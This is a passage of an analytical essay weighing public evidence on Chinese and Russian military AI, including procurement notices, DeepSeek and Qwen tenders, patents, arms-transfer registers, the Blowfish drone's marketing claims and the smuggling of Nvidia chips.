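The large studies of Chinese procurement use purchase requests and contract awards, and none follows purchases through delivery and testing. Evidence that a system is in service tends to come from other sources. Sichuan Tengden, a drone company founded in 2016, won six AI-related contracts from the PLA in 2023 and 2024. It also sold the PLA Rocket Force the TB-001 combat drone. Outsiders know the TB-001 is in service because the Rocket Force has flown it on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. Those flights don't show how much of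 the flying or searching the drone's software does by itself.

### What CSET counted

CSET first looked at 2020 and identified 343 contracts for AI-related equipment among more than 66,000 procurement records that PLA units and state-owned defense companies had published. It put the AI share at about 1.9 percent of the public PLA contracts awarded between April and November 2020. But 343 is only 0.5 percent of 66,000, so the higher figure must refer to a smaller set of awarded contracts, roughly 18,000 if all 343 are included. CSET also judged that the PLA probably spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, about as much as the US military. The PLA publishes no such total, so that estimate depends on assumptions about undisclosed purchases.

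In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024, which named 1,560 winning organizations. They researched the 338 that had won at least two contracts, counting subsidiaries' wins as their parent companies' wins. Nearly three-quarters of the 338 were companies that reported no state ownership. These companies won 764 contracts, more than state-owned enterprises did, but their contracts totaled only $100.8 million, compared with $242.9 million for state-owned enterprises.

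In these figures, state-owned companies were well ahead by value, and an award notice can't show that anything was delivered. The claim in *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (Sun, 2026) that private firms "are doing most of the delivering" therefore goes further than the figures support.

The trend over time is also uncertain. McFaul and colleagues counted 1,039 AI-related awards from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. They call this a 16 percent rise, but their counts give 20 percent. The value of the awards rose by 12.5 percent. Records for the first four months of 2023 are missing, and the authors say they cannot draw definite conclusions about the trend. Elsewhere they write that the PLA "significantly expanded" its AI procurement, which is a stronger claim than these numbers support.

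*China's Military AI Wish List*, from CSET, covers the latest and largest collection, with more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from 2023 and 2024. CSET used keyword searches and OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1-mini to find them in a larger set of documents. It also used the model to translate each request and extract the main details. Researchers then read a large subset and checked the original Chinese. They found requests for software to recognize submarines by sound, improve torpedo homing and calculate satellite orbits. One buyer wanted a system for making deepfakes, with a library of material in at least ten languages.

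The 9,000 requests and 2,857 awards do not show that about a third of the requests led to a contract. CSET's requests include early disclosures of an intention to buy as well as formal tenders, so a single purchase could appear more than once. Some award notices are missing, and the PLA need not publish every award. Calculating a success rate would require tracing individual requests to their outcomes, which neither study does.

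### What the published notices leave out

CSET's collections contain no classified documents, and among the 9,000 requests it found none for a major weapons system. That absence is almost no evidence about whether China is buying major weapons with AI in them. According to McFaul and colleagues, contracts for most such weapons have traditionally gone to state-owned companies, usually without competition. One would therefore expect to see no public requests for them even if China were buying them.

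Selective publication of procurement notices can make weapons look like a much smaller share of the PLA's AI projects than they are. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the PLA has 1,000 AI projects, of which 800 are small jobs for commercial companies and 200 are weapons. If it publishes notices for 90 percent of the small jobs and 5 percent of the weapons, outsiders will see 720 small jobs and 10 weapons. Weapons will make up about 1 percent of the published projects but 20 percent of the actual total.

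The same problem affects the finding about private companies. CSET thinks the PLA publishes such detailed requests partly to reach commercial suppliers that have not worked with it before. If so, the public record will be full of commercial suppliers and the products they sell, such as software, cameras and small drones. McFaul and colleagues accept that their data may not represent Chinese military AI procurement as a whole. Their evidence that private firms take part is strong, but these firms' share of the work could be far lower once secret contracts are included.

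The budgets are small. The 2,090 award notices that include a price, out of 2,857, total $535.5 million over two years, or about $256,000 each. Many of the requests also require the finished product within three to six months. CSET reads these as signs that the PLA is experimenting with many cheap prototypes and doesn't expect all of them to succeed. That is probably right for much of the software, but a supplier can also deliver ordinary cameras and servers within a few months, so a short schedule alone doesn't show that a project is experimental. A low-priced project can also be important, because a unit may get something useful for very little money by downloading a free AI model and paying a contractor to adapt it.

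Successful projects may disappear from public procurement records. McFaul and colleagues note that a company that does well on a public contract can gain access to later contracts that are open only by invitation or go to a single supplier. If the PLA tries ten prototypes under public contracts and then privately buys thousands of copies of the best one, outsiders will see only the ten experiments, and the record will look much the same as if all ten had failed.

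CSET's count of 1,560 winning organizations may also overstate the number of teams developing AI. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), based on more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records, describes single-employee companies whose only business is bidding for one buyer. WireScreen was studying chip purchases, where suppliers have a special reason to hide, so such companies may be less common among CSET's winners.

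### How much of it is AI?

The CSET collections of 2023–2024 documents define "AI-related" broadly, including hardware that "may incorporate or enable" AI and the collection, processing or labeling of data. For the award notices, McFaul and colleagues searched project titles for keywords that included "data," "server," "module" and "simulation," and GPT-4.1-mini separately classified each notice. The researchers accepted the result if the two methods agreed; otherwise, a person decided. This is a sensible way to sort thousands of documents. The researchers also checked a sample of the model's work by hand, but they would not routinely catch a server purchase that both methods had wrongly counted as AI.

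The later study of requests also tends to count unclear cases as military AI. Some of the requests about space were so short that CSET couldn't tell whether "algorithm" meant AI or the ordinary mathematics of orbits, but it included them. The Chinese word for "target" in these requests may refer to any object that software detects, with no plan to attack it. Many requests about the sea could serve research or safe navigation, but CSET assumed a military or security purpose because the PLA was the buyer. CSET explains all these choices, but they make "9,000 AI requests" a poor measure of how much military AI China is buying, even if most of the individual readings are correct.

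Outsiders cannot easily check those readings. The requests are no longer online, and CSET decided not to cite individual documents, partly because of their sensitivity, though it invites readers to get in touch with questions about sources. Readers therefore have to trust CSET's selection and translation of a few quoted phrases. For the 2020 study, by contrast, CSET published the raw contract data, so anyone who doubts that a contract involved AI can look it up. The 2025 study names many projects in Chinese, along with their winners. There is no particular reason to think CSET got the quoted phrases wrong, but a government that wanted to act on a single alarming request should ask to see the whole document.

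### DeepSeek and Qwen in military notices

Since 2025, much of the attention has gone to procurement notices that name commercial language models, the technology behind chatbots. Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and one that mentioned Alibaba's rival model, Qwen. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) drew on a larger set of several hundred tenders, which Cheung had analyzed over six months. Reuters could not verify all of them.

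These requests cover both office work and warfare. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) describes a unit that wanted DeepSeek for translation, document writing and flight path analysis. Another request was for a DeepSeek-enabled system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. In March 2025, a unit in Anhui Province sought a cyber range (a network on which soldiers practice attack and defense) that would work with DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration."

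Cheung and Lau conclude from procurement documents that the PLA "is adopting" DeepSeek. McFaul and Bresnick also write that the Chinese military is "actively adopting" commercial models, but near the end of the same article they say that their data do not allow comprehensive claims about adoption. The caveat is more accurate, because the documents show that many PLA units want these models and that some have paid contractors to install them, but not how many soldiers use them or whether the results are good.

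In November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives added more recent notices in the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), a joint investigation that mainly concerned American businesses. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarizes the military records:

- In October 2024 a buyer wanted GLM models, from the Chinese company Zhipu, for a military office network.
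- A January 2026 notice was for servers on which developers could use both DeepSeek and Qwen, as part of an "intelligent command information system."
- In May a request for comments, a step that comes before any purchase, named DeepSeek, Qwen and two other model families. All had to run on an internal network with no internet access.
- A notice of July 2 asked for DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records and assist with clinical decisions.
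- A notice of July 10 specified DeepSeek for a cyber range.

The committees did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. The claim "China's military uses Qwen" would be true if one military hospital drafted its records with Qwen, so it means little without a specific use. Several buyers also named more than one model, which suggests that they had not chosen between them or wanted to be able to switch.

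The July 10 notice contains the same two phrases, "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration," that McFaul and Bresnick quote from the Anhui notice of March 2025. The PLA may have repeated a failed tender or started a second stage of the same project, or another unit may have copied the wording. An analyst who treats the two notices as evidence of two cyber ranges could be counting one range twice.

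It is also hard to tell from these notices whether the AI companies cooperate with the military. DeepSeek and Qwen are open-weight models, which means their developers publish the trained parameters and anyone can download and run them. Airbnb uses Qwen for customer support and told the committees that it had never paid a Chinese model developer or signed a commercial agreement with one. A PLA contractor could do the same. A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. That may be true, but a tender that names DeepSeek is weak evidence for it, because the military could run the model without the company's cooperation.

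For Zhipu, the committees had evidence besides tenders: people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had reportedly visited its Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees said with "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and the company. They did not say what the visitors discussed, and a customer who wanted help with an office system might also visit. The report released by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) has a classified annex, so the committees may know more than they can publish, but readers can weigh only the published evidence.

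### A supplier that falsified its bid

A contract award may not show that the buyer has examined the supplier and found it able to do the work. On February 8, 2026, the procurement department of the PLA's Cyberspace Force announced that Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology had submitted falsified materials in a bid. It banned the company, its legal representative and the agent who handled the bid from all military procurement for a year. According to Sun, 100 Trust has 266 employees, clearance to work on classified projects and some of the PLA's largest contracts for building DeepSeek into military systems.

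The ban shows that a company could pass a security check, win major contracts and still submit false documents to the same customer. An award is therefore evidence that the buyer believed the supplier, but the buyer may have been mistaken. The ban doesn't prove that this company's DeepSeek contracts were fraudulent or that its products failed, because Sun does not identify the falsified bid or say whether it won.

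The case also shows that the PLA catches some cheats, though outsiders don't know how many it misses. Sun calls such violations "common enough" in PLA procurement and blames demand for AI that has outgrown the supply of capable firms. He also points to the removal of more than 100 senior officers, many of them over procurement corruption. Where officials take bribes, a contract may go to the company that paid rather than the one with the best software. This is a plausible reason to give contract awards in general less weight as evidence, though one ban is not enough to determine how much less.

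Sun suggests that analysts use better signs than the number of contracts, such as repeat awards, hiring and verified delivery records. Delivery records would help a great deal, but repeat awards are less reliable because 100 Trust had won several large contracts.

### Patents and research papers

A patent application asks for exclusive rights to an invention. The applicant need not have a working product, so patents don't necessarily indicate operational technology, as Reuters notes. In 2025 Beihang University, known for its military aviation research, applied to patent a method that uses DeepSeek to help drone swarms make better decisions against small, slow, low-flying aircraft. The application is good evidence that people at Beihang were working on the problem and thought their method worth protecting, but very weak evidence that the PLA has such a swarm. China also keeps some defense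 patents secret, so the most sensitive inventions are unlikely to appear in a public search.

Reuters saw about two dozen tenders and patents for drones that can recognize and track targets or fly in formation with little human help. These abilities could be used for either terminal guidance or autonomous target selection.

Patent applications can be better evidence of the tools researchers used. Over about two years, the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and a group of seven defense-linked universities filed 35 that mentioned Nvidia's A100, an American chip under export controls, and 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips. An inventor has little reason to claim falsely that a system was trained on a restricted foreign chip. But the applications do not show when or how the universities got the chips, or whether the work led to any weapon.

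Research papers are more likely to report results, though usually the authors' own. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University wrote that their DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that a conventional team of planners would need 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this. The comparison is also odd, because the team would have to assess a scenario about every 17 seconds for 48 hours without sleep, and no staff plans a battle that way.

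### What remains public in Russia

Russia also has an official purchasing website, where government bodies and state-owned companies post tenders and contracts. Secret defense orders do not appear there. In March 2022, shortly after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a government decree exempted state companies under foreign sanctions from publishing their purchases and suppliers on the site. Most large Russian arms makers are under sanctions, so the exemption covers many of the companies whose records would be most useful. Hospitals, schools and town councils still post their tenders. Less sensitive military and research bodies may also post occasional notices, but it is unclear what share of military buying those notices represent.

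All the counts in the CSET studies are of Chinese procurement records, and they cannot be compared with a count of Russian notices. If a search found thousands of Chinese requests for military AI and a few dozen Russian ones, the gap might reflect only what each government allows its buyers to publish. Finding no Russian tender for target-recognition software, for example, would hardly be evidence that Russia was not buying it, since any such tender would probably be hidden. A published Russian notice could still be good evidence of the purchase it describes.

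Outside researchers have read thousands of Chinese procurement requests but have seen almost nothing of how the products perform in war. In Russia's case, they can examine drones that crash in Ukraine but seldom see the orders for them. The difference in access to records may be shrinking, because the Chinese requests that CSET studied have also gone offline, and Sun reports that Beijing has restricted foreign access to company registers and court records. If researchers find fewer Chinese requests for AI in the next few years, they will have to work out whether the PLA is buying less AI or publishing fewer of its requests.

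## Arms exports and the trade in chips and parts

When a country sells a weapon abroad, people it does not control learn about it. The buyer's crews fly it and complain about its faults, and crashes are eventually photographed. *The Sky's the Limit* (2025), a study by India's Takshashila Institution, reports that China sells armed drones to about 18 countries, and that its main customers include Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt. Records of such exports are evidence of which weapons changed hands. Chinese and Russian weapons makers also buy foreign chips and parts, and the import records are evidence of what they had to build with, though they may reveal little about what they built.

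### What the arms registers record

The UN General Assembly created the Register of Conventional Arms in 1991. Each year the UN asks every member state to report the major weapons it exported and imported, in seven categories that run from battle tanks to missiles. Reporting is voluntary. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) keeps the other main public record, a database compiled from newspapers, company announcements, government documents and the UN Register itself. Each entry lists the supplier, the recipient, the weapon, the numbers ordered and delivered, and the years, with brackets around any figure that SIPRI is unsure of.

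According to SIPRI's *Sources and methods*, its arms transfers database includes unmanned aircraft only if they weigh at least 20 kilograms when loaded, and it leaves out technology transfers and most components. A country could therefore export thousands of small camera drones or target-recognition software without the transfers appearing in the database.

Neither record has a field for what a weapon's software does. *Armed uncrewed systems*, from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), gives the UN Register's definition of an armed helicopter drone, which depends on the rotor, the weapons and an "integrated fire control and aiming system." A drone whose pilot aims by video and a drone that picks its own targets can both meet that definition. If a country exported ten of each, its report could correctly list 20 armed helicopter drones.

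SIPRI also gives each type of weapon a "trend-indicator value," a score for comparing the volume of arms that countries trade. SIPRI bases the score on known production costs or, where it doesn't know the cost, on a comparison of features such as weight, speed, range, payload and type of electronics. A software update that let a drone choose its own targets probably wouldn't change its score. A rise in the score for Chinese drone exports would show that China was delivering more or larger drones, but not that the drones were becoming more autonomous.

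An entry in the SIPRI database is better evidence of a sale than a press release, because SIPRI requires reliable information that a buyer has placed an order or that deliveries have begun. But the entry may not be independent of the press release, so an analyst who finds a company announcement, a news story and a database entry for the same sale may have only one original source.

### How fully China and Russia report

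In 2025, 75 states reported to the UN Register, up from 71 in 2024, according to UNODA (2026). In the early 2000s, more than 110 did so every year. UNODA nonetheless estimates that the register captures about 90 percent of the volume of the world's arms trade, because the largest exporters report fairly regularly. Warships and fighter jets make up much of that volume, so the estimate suggests that the register covers them well. It is weak evidence that drones are covered, because a few hundred missing drones would barely change the total.

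Russia did not report its 2022 transfers. It had missed only one earlier year, 2011, according to Wezeman and Wezeman's *International transparency in arms procurement and military expenditure as confidence-building measures*. China did not report in 2021, after reporting every year for a decade, and neither did the United States. SIPRI notes that neither government publicly explained why. China had evidently resumed reporting by 2023, since Russia was the only one of the ten largest exporters not to report that year.

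China has also joined the Arms Trade Treaty, which requires annual reports. Stohl and Bramlett's *Ten Years of ATT Reporting* (2025) found that China had filed every report it owed, but always privately, so that only the treaty's secretariat and other member states could read them. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that China "strictly fulfills" its obligations under the treaty, but the public cannot check what the reports contain. Russia is not a member and owes no reports.

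China is not alone in this. Of the 72 members that had reported their 2024 transfers by October 2025, 22 did so privately, including Brazil and the Philippines. Some public reports are also incomplete. Australia gave the value but not the number of the unmanned combat aircraft it sent to Ukraine, and Poland omitted its donations to Ukraine. Four of the 22 states that publicly reported exports of major weapons listed only the exports they had authorized, and an authorization, like a contract award, does not prove delivery.

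A buyer's report can sometimes fill gaps in a seller's, but the main buyers of Chinese drones have poor reporting records. By the end of 2023, according to Wezeman and Wezeman, Saudi Arabia had never reported to the UN Register, Egypt had reported only for 1992, and Pakistan had not reported for any year after 2015. *Reporting to the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms for 2017* (Wezeman 2019) found that participation was particularly low in regions with international tensions and conflict.

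The reports that governments do submit may be incomplete. The American report for 2022 listed 44 combat aircraft delivered to seven countries, but other public US records show at least 17 more, 12 of them for Qatar. A missing entry for a few Chinese drones is therefore very weak evidence that nobody bought them. According to Janes (2020), outsiders learned that Nigeria had Chinese CH-3 armed drones when photographs of a crashed one appeared in January 2015.

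Total arms exports don't show how capable a country's military AI is. Russian arms exports fell in 2021–2025 while world deliveries grew by 9.2 percent, according to SIPRI figures in Ukrinform's *Russian arms exports show sharp decline*. Russia was fighting a large war for most of that period and needed its own weapons, so it might never have offered a drone with excellent software for sale.

### The Blowfish helicopter drone

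The Blowfish, a small helicopter drone made by the Chinese company Ziyan, became the best-known example of China supposedly exporting "killer robots." The A2 model is 1.87 meters long, weighs at most 38 kilograms at take-off and can carry 12 kilograms, according to a company statement in Global Times' *Oddly shaped Chinese combat-ready helicopter drone popular in international market* (2019). Ziyan said many countries' militaries had shown interest after it flew the drone at an exhibition in Malaysia. The later A3 could carry small rockets, machine guns or a magazine of eight tubes for dropping shells, according to Air Recognition's *MAKS 2019*, a report from a Moscow air show.

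Ziyan advertised that the A3 "autonomously performs more complex combat missions," including "targeted precision strikes," according to UAS Vision's *China Negotiates Autonomous Gunships for Pakistan and Saudi Arabia*. This does not necessarily mean that the A3 selects its own targets. Army Recognition describes the "autonomous mode" of an earlier model, the Blowfish 1, as an alternative to steering by hand from the ground station. That drone came with ready-made mission templates and could take off and land by itself. If a person enters a building's coordinates and the drone flies there and drops a bomb, the company can truthfully say that the drone performed a precision strike autonomously, even though a person chose the target.

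Two American statements from 2019 gave the advertising more authority than it deserved. In February, Gregory Allen wrote in a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that China "already exports armed autonomous platforms and surveillance AI." He also wrote that Ziyan was negotiating to sell the Blowfish A2 to Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Allen later rebutted Kalashnikov's claims about its AI drones, in 2022. When Asia Times' *Is China exporting killer robots to Mideast* quoted his paper in November 2019, he was working for the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The article introduced him by that job, so a reader could easily have mistaken the think-tank paper for an official assessment.

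The other statement came from Mark Esper, then the US defense secretary. According to Futurism, he said in November that China was already selling "some of its most advanced military aerial drones" to Middle Eastern buyers. That remark did not mention autonomy, but Esper added that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones advertised as capable of full autonomy, including lethal strikes. He described the advertising accurately, but Futurism called the Blowfish models "autonomous killbots" and announced that the era of killer robots had arrived.

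These articles are not fully independent of one another. Futurism and UAS Vision cite the same report by the news site Defense One, and Asia Times and UAS Vision carry almost the same passage about Allen, word for word. Together, the articles add very little to Ziyan's own account of whether the drone could choose its targets.

The evidence that Ziyan delivered any drones is somewhat better. At a Chinese air show in November 2018, a company representative said Abu Dhabi was already a customer and Saudi Arabia and Pakistan were in discussions. Genty-Boudry's *MAKS 2019* quotes a company spokesperson as saying that the drone "should be starting its deployment within the Emirate forces." The introduction to the same short article drops the qualification and says the drone "is under deployment," and Air Recognition also presents the deployment as fact, though nobody had produced new evidence.

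The evidence for Nigeria is stronger. Military Africa, a website that covers African armed forces, includes the Blowfish in its list of Nigerian Army drones. *Weapons of Influence*, a study published by the US Army War College, also links Nigeria to the Blowfish, but it cites a July 2023 Military Africa report, so it is not independent evidence. Nigeria probably received some of the drones, but these sources do not show how many, or whether Nigerian crews use any automated functions beyond take-off and landing.

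At 38 kilograms, the Blowfish is heavy enough to be included in SIPRI's database if SIPRI could verify an order or a delivery. But SIPRI does not count weapons supplied for evaluation, so the Emirates could have tested a few without their appearing in the database. An entry would show only that the weapons were delivered. No public source is known to confirm that a Blowfish has ever selected and attacked a target by itself, for any buyer.

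The evidence for the five claims about the drone varies greatly in strength. The drone certainly exists, and the demonstration in Malaysia is good evidence that it flies. Nigerian use is likely and Emirati use is plausible, though the number of drones is unknown. The claim that it chooses its own targets rests on an ambiguous advertisement. Sales brochures are a poor source on testing and control because they are very unlikely to include how often a weapon attacks the wrong thing.

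### Export versions and buyers' experience

A foreign buyer may not get the same model of drone that the seller's own forces fly, partly because of price. In testimony to a US congressional commission on China, April Herlevi (2023) called affordability the most important influence on Chinese arms sales and said that an older variant was often the more realistic purchase for countries with modest budgets. The testimony was about Chinese weapons in general, but the point applies easily to drones.

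Sellers also withhold capabilities to protect secrets or keep an advantage over the buyer. Pakistan bought the J-10CE, an export version of a Chinese fighter. Asian Military Review's *Chinese Political Ambition Restrains Defence Exports* reported that, as of about 2024, China was understood not to have cleared its long-range PL-15 missile for release to Pakistan. That had changed by the fighting of May 2025, when wreckage of an export version of the missile came down in India. An analyst who relied on the earlier report would have underestimated what Pakistan's fighters could do.

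A seller can hold back software much more easily than a missile. It can leave out a targeting function or supply an older recognition model, and the exported drone will look the same as the domestic one. It may also keep updating the domestic version after the sale. If an exported Chinese drone keeps losing its target, that is therefore good evidence about the buyer's version but weak evidence about the PLA's.

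Success in an exported drone is more informative. If a buyer's drone demonstrably finds and selects its own targets, Chinese industry can build such a drone, and China would seldom sell something it could not supply to its own army. But the PLA may not want it, so the export is only indirect evidence of what Chinese units have. According to Genty-Boudry's article, the Chinese government had acquired the Blowfish for civil security, not for war.

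Buyers know things that registers don't record, such as how many hours a drone flies between repairs or how often it loses its radio link. They also have less reason than the maker to exaggerate its performance. In April 2019 General Stephen Townsend of the US military's Africa Command told a Senate committee that Nigeria's air force seldom used its CH-3 drones because of their "poor quality." His complaint is more useful than a brochure because it concerned a weapon in service. But it came from an American general rather than a Nigerian crew, and he argued in the same testimony that Chinese sales complicated American assistance to African countries.

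Nigeria's purchases suggest a more mixed picture. Military Africa's list of the air force's drones also includes two other Chinese types, the CH-4 and the Wing Loong II. A customer who thought all Chinese drones worthless would be unlikely to buy three types, though it might still do so because they were cheap and arrived quickly, the attractions Townsend himself mentioned. Neither his complaint nor the purchases are evidence about targeting software, since a drone can be of poor quality simply because its engine fails.

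A drone's combat record also depends on the conditions in which it was used. Middle Eastern forces have flown drones heavily against insurgents, mostly where the insurgents could do little to stop them, according to the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS, 2026). Results against better-equipped states have varied, and Iran's drone attacks on Israel in 2024 and 2025 failed. If a Chinese drone works well for a Gulf customer over open desert with a steady radio link, that doesn't show it could find a camouflaged vehicle under heavy jamming. The most useful details in a buyer's report would be who chose each target and what happened when the link failed, but buyers seldom publish them.

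### Tracing chips and parts

Customs records cover much more trade than the arms registers, but give less detail about each item. Exporters normally declare the type, quantity, value and destination of their goods, and assign them a code from the Harmonized System, which customs services use worldwide to classify goods. The codes are too broad to distinguish a processor for a washing machine from one for a drone, and both may be legal to export. Such chips are often dual-use, meaning that they have civilian and military uses.

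If customs figures show only that $10 million of processors went from Hong Kong to Russia in a month, the goods could be a million simple chips at $10 each or 20,000 small AI computers at $500 each. Records of individual shipments, which commercial data firms sell for some countries, may name the product and narrow this down.

Analysts can check trade figures by comparing what the exporter and the importer report. If China reports selling Russia more electronics than Russia reports buying, one side has made a mistake or hidden something. Russia made this comparison much harder in 2022, when it stopped publishing detailed trade statistics. Most of what outsiders now know about its imports comes from the figures of countries that sell to it and from the parts found in its weapons.

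For sensitive goods, a seller may also ask the buyer to name the end user, the person or organization that will ultimately use them. The resulting document records only what the buyer said. A distributor may sell modules in good faith to a robotics company that later resells them, and the manufacturer may see no record of the resale. Goods can also pass through a third country (transshipment), in which case the first customs form names a place where they stop only briefly.

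Nvidia, the American company that designs many of the world's AI chips, denies selling its small Jetson Orin computers in Russia. According to The Insider, it says that third-party resellers offer them widely and that it cannot track each device. Nvidia has an interest in saying so, but the explanation is credible for a cheap product with many civilian customers. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) likewise describes the module as unavailable from Nvidia in Russia but available through resale. Nvidia's sales records could therefore be accurate and still list no Russian buyers.

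The most widely quoted evidence on the Russian supply route dates from 2024. American officials told Reuters that year that China and Hong Kong remained major transshipment points for restricted technology, although the flow of chips seemed to be slowing. Ukrainian authorities said that about 60 percent of the foreign components in Russian weapons came through China. Ukraine wants tighter enforcement, which gives it a reason to stress the problem, but it also has more Russian wreckage to examine than anyone else. The figure covers foreign components of every kind, so it cannot show how many AI processors took that route. It also does not show that the Chinese government approved the sales.

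In August 2026 Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding an Nvidia Jetson Orin in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom. The Jetson's markings showed that it was produced in March 2025, three years after the West imposed sweeping export restrictions on Russia. Russia therefore could not have stockpiled it before the restrictions, and at least one supply route was still working in 2025. The date does not show whether that route ran through China.

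Dates matter just as much for chips in China. In September 2022 the US Commerce Department banned exports to China of Nvidia's A100 and H100, data-center chips used to train large AI models. The US government has revised its rules several times since, and in January 2026 it began to consider licenses for sales of the more advanced H200 to China case by case. The legality of exporting a particular chip may therefore have changed from one year to the next. A license applies to a particular buyer and use, and does not show who will be using the chip a year later.

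Military-linked Chinese researchers mention A100s in patent applications, some from June 2025, but this does not prove that the chips were smuggled. Reuters could not determine whether the chips had entered China before the ban. An ordinary Chinese company could have bought A100s lawfully until September 2022 and later rented or sold them to a university.

Any H200 chip in a Russian server must have arrived in spite of US export controls, because the H200 reached the market in 2024, after the United States had banned such exports to Russia. In December 2025 a Russian manufacturer, Delta Computers, unveiled the Delta Sprut XL, whose datasheet lists support for up to 20 H200s. Sokolov treats this as evidence that Russia relies on smuggled chips. The company's founder admitted that "for now, we are on foreign chips," which deserves some weight because it is an awkward admission for a firm selling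 a Russian AI platform. But the datasheet does not show how many H200s the company has obtained, how many machines it has sold or whether the military bought any.

### "They have the chip, so they have the capability"

Ukrainian engineers have found Nvidia's Jetson Orin module in several Russian weapons. Nvidia designed the module, which costs several hundred dollars, for civilian uses such as robotics and computer vision. It has enough computing power to process a drone's camera images in flight, without a link to a computer on the ground.

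But the software running on the module determines what the drone does with the images. Sokolov reports that the Russian V2U uses such a module to navigate over terrain without GPS and to coordinate with other drones. The same module could keep a camera fixed on a vehicle that a pilot had marked, which would be terminal guidance, or search for vehicles and choose one, which would be autonomous target selection. It could also do civilian work, such as counting apples in an orchard. Buying the module is the easiest step, and somebody still has to write and train the software for any of these jobs. A weapon that recognizes vehicles also needs suitable pictures of vehicles for training, and tests to find out how often it mistakes a tractor for a tank.

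A record of someone buying these modules, like a brochure that uses the word "autonomous," is weak evidence that a drone can select targets autonomously. Workshops also buy them for drones that have only visual navigation or terminal guidance. The evidence is even weaker if the buyer might not be building drones.

Failing to find a purchase is weak evidence too. A workshop could have bought its modules through a reseller, or used one of the many other small computers that can run image-recognition software. An analyst could infer a lack of capability only if the part had no substitute and the trade records were nearly complete, and neither is true for a cheap civilian part.

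Each drone with onboard image processing needs its own module, so the number of modules limits how many can be fielded, however good the software is. Money is unlikely to be the obstacle, since at $500 each, modules for 10,000 drones would cost $5 million. If shipment records showed 10,000 modules reaching a known drone factory, that would be strong evidence that the factory planned to mass-produce such drones. The records would not show whether a person or software would choose the targets.

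With data-center chips, by contrast, quantity limits what a country can train. Developers measure a training job by its total computation, which depends on the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. Suppose a large language model takes 10,000 chips running for 100 days, or a million chip-days. A Sprut XL with all 20 of its chips installed would need 50,000 days, or about 137 years, if it could do the job at all. Fifty such machines, perfectly linked, would need nearly three years, and competitors would have trained newer models by then.

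A credible estimate of how many data-center chips a country has can support a claim about the largest model it could train. It doesn't show what the country has trained, since the owners might use the chips badly or for something else. The limit is also approximate, because better training methods reduce the computation needed for a given result and a developer may rent computers in another country. Still, if Russia had only a few hundred H200s, a Russian claim to have trained a model as large as the best American ones would be very hard to believe.

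Sokolov argues that Russia depends on smuggled hardware that it "cannot scale." This is plausible, because a parcel of small modules is much easier to hide than a steady supply of tens of thousands of expensive chips, which also need buildings, power and maintenance. Russian factories are unlikely to make up the difference soon. Russia plans to master 28-nanometer production by 2030, but that technology dates from 2011, and today's leading AI chips use far finer processes. Russian experts admit that the country lags in generative AI, which is consistent with a chip shortage.

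Much military AI needs less computing power than the ceiling. Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it, so a single large server could run an open-weight model from a Chinese or American company. Training software to recognize vehicles also takes only a modest number of chips. The PLA Rocket Force University of Engineering filed a patent in June 2025 for a system that detects targets in images taken from the air or space, and said that it had used A100s for the training. The patent is evidence of access to some A100s but not of a large supply, which such a system would not need.

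Nvidia's statements about China need the same scrutiny as a weapons maker's, because Nvidia earns money from chip sales and has a reason to play down their military value. A spokesman, John Rizzo, told Reuters that small quantities of old, second-hand chips do not "enable anything new," and that using restricted products for military applications would be a "nonstarter" without support, software and maintenance. The Rocket Force patent suggests that at least one military university got useful work out of A100s, with or without Nvidia's support. But Rizzo could still be right that such chips don't enable anything new, since the university might have been able to train the same system on other chips.

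Rizzo also said that China has "more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications." Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao, who leads a research center at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, had told Reuters in 2024 that American restrictions affected its AI research "to some degree." Zhu's statement deserves some weight because he is closer to the research and the admission is mildly embarrassing. Both statements may be true, because a military can have enough chips to run its weapons but too few for its researchers' largest experiments.

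China's domestic chips also make it risky to infer a lack of capability from a lack of Nvidia hardware. Landship Information Technology, a Chinese company that puts AI systems into military vehicles, said in a 2025 white paper that its technology could rapidly identify targets in satellite images using Huawei chips. The paper was promotional and may exaggerate. But the task does not require an American chip, and the product would not appear in Nvidia's export records.

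## Demonstrations and combat footage

Video can show a weapon moving, firing or hitting something, which customs records and purchase notices cannot. Parade footage shows at least that an object exists and can move. A test video may also show that the weapon hit a target once. Exercise footage can show that a particular unit has the weapon and has practised with it, and a strike recording can show that the weapon reached a real enemy.

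The publisher chooses what to release, however, and rarely releases failures. A drone that hits its target on one flight in ten has an 88 percent chance of at least one hit in 20 flights, and its maker needs only one good recording. A drone that hits nine times in ten could produce the same video, so viewers who don't know how many flights the maker filmed can hardly tell the two apart.

Footage can easily leave out a human operator, because a radio link is invisible and the pilot may be sitting in a truck a kilometer away. The crew at a test range usually knows where the target is and can pick a clear day with no jamming. Software that finds a truck in an open field under those conditions may miss one parked under a camouflage net.

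### Russian weapons from the Uran-9 to the Lancet-3

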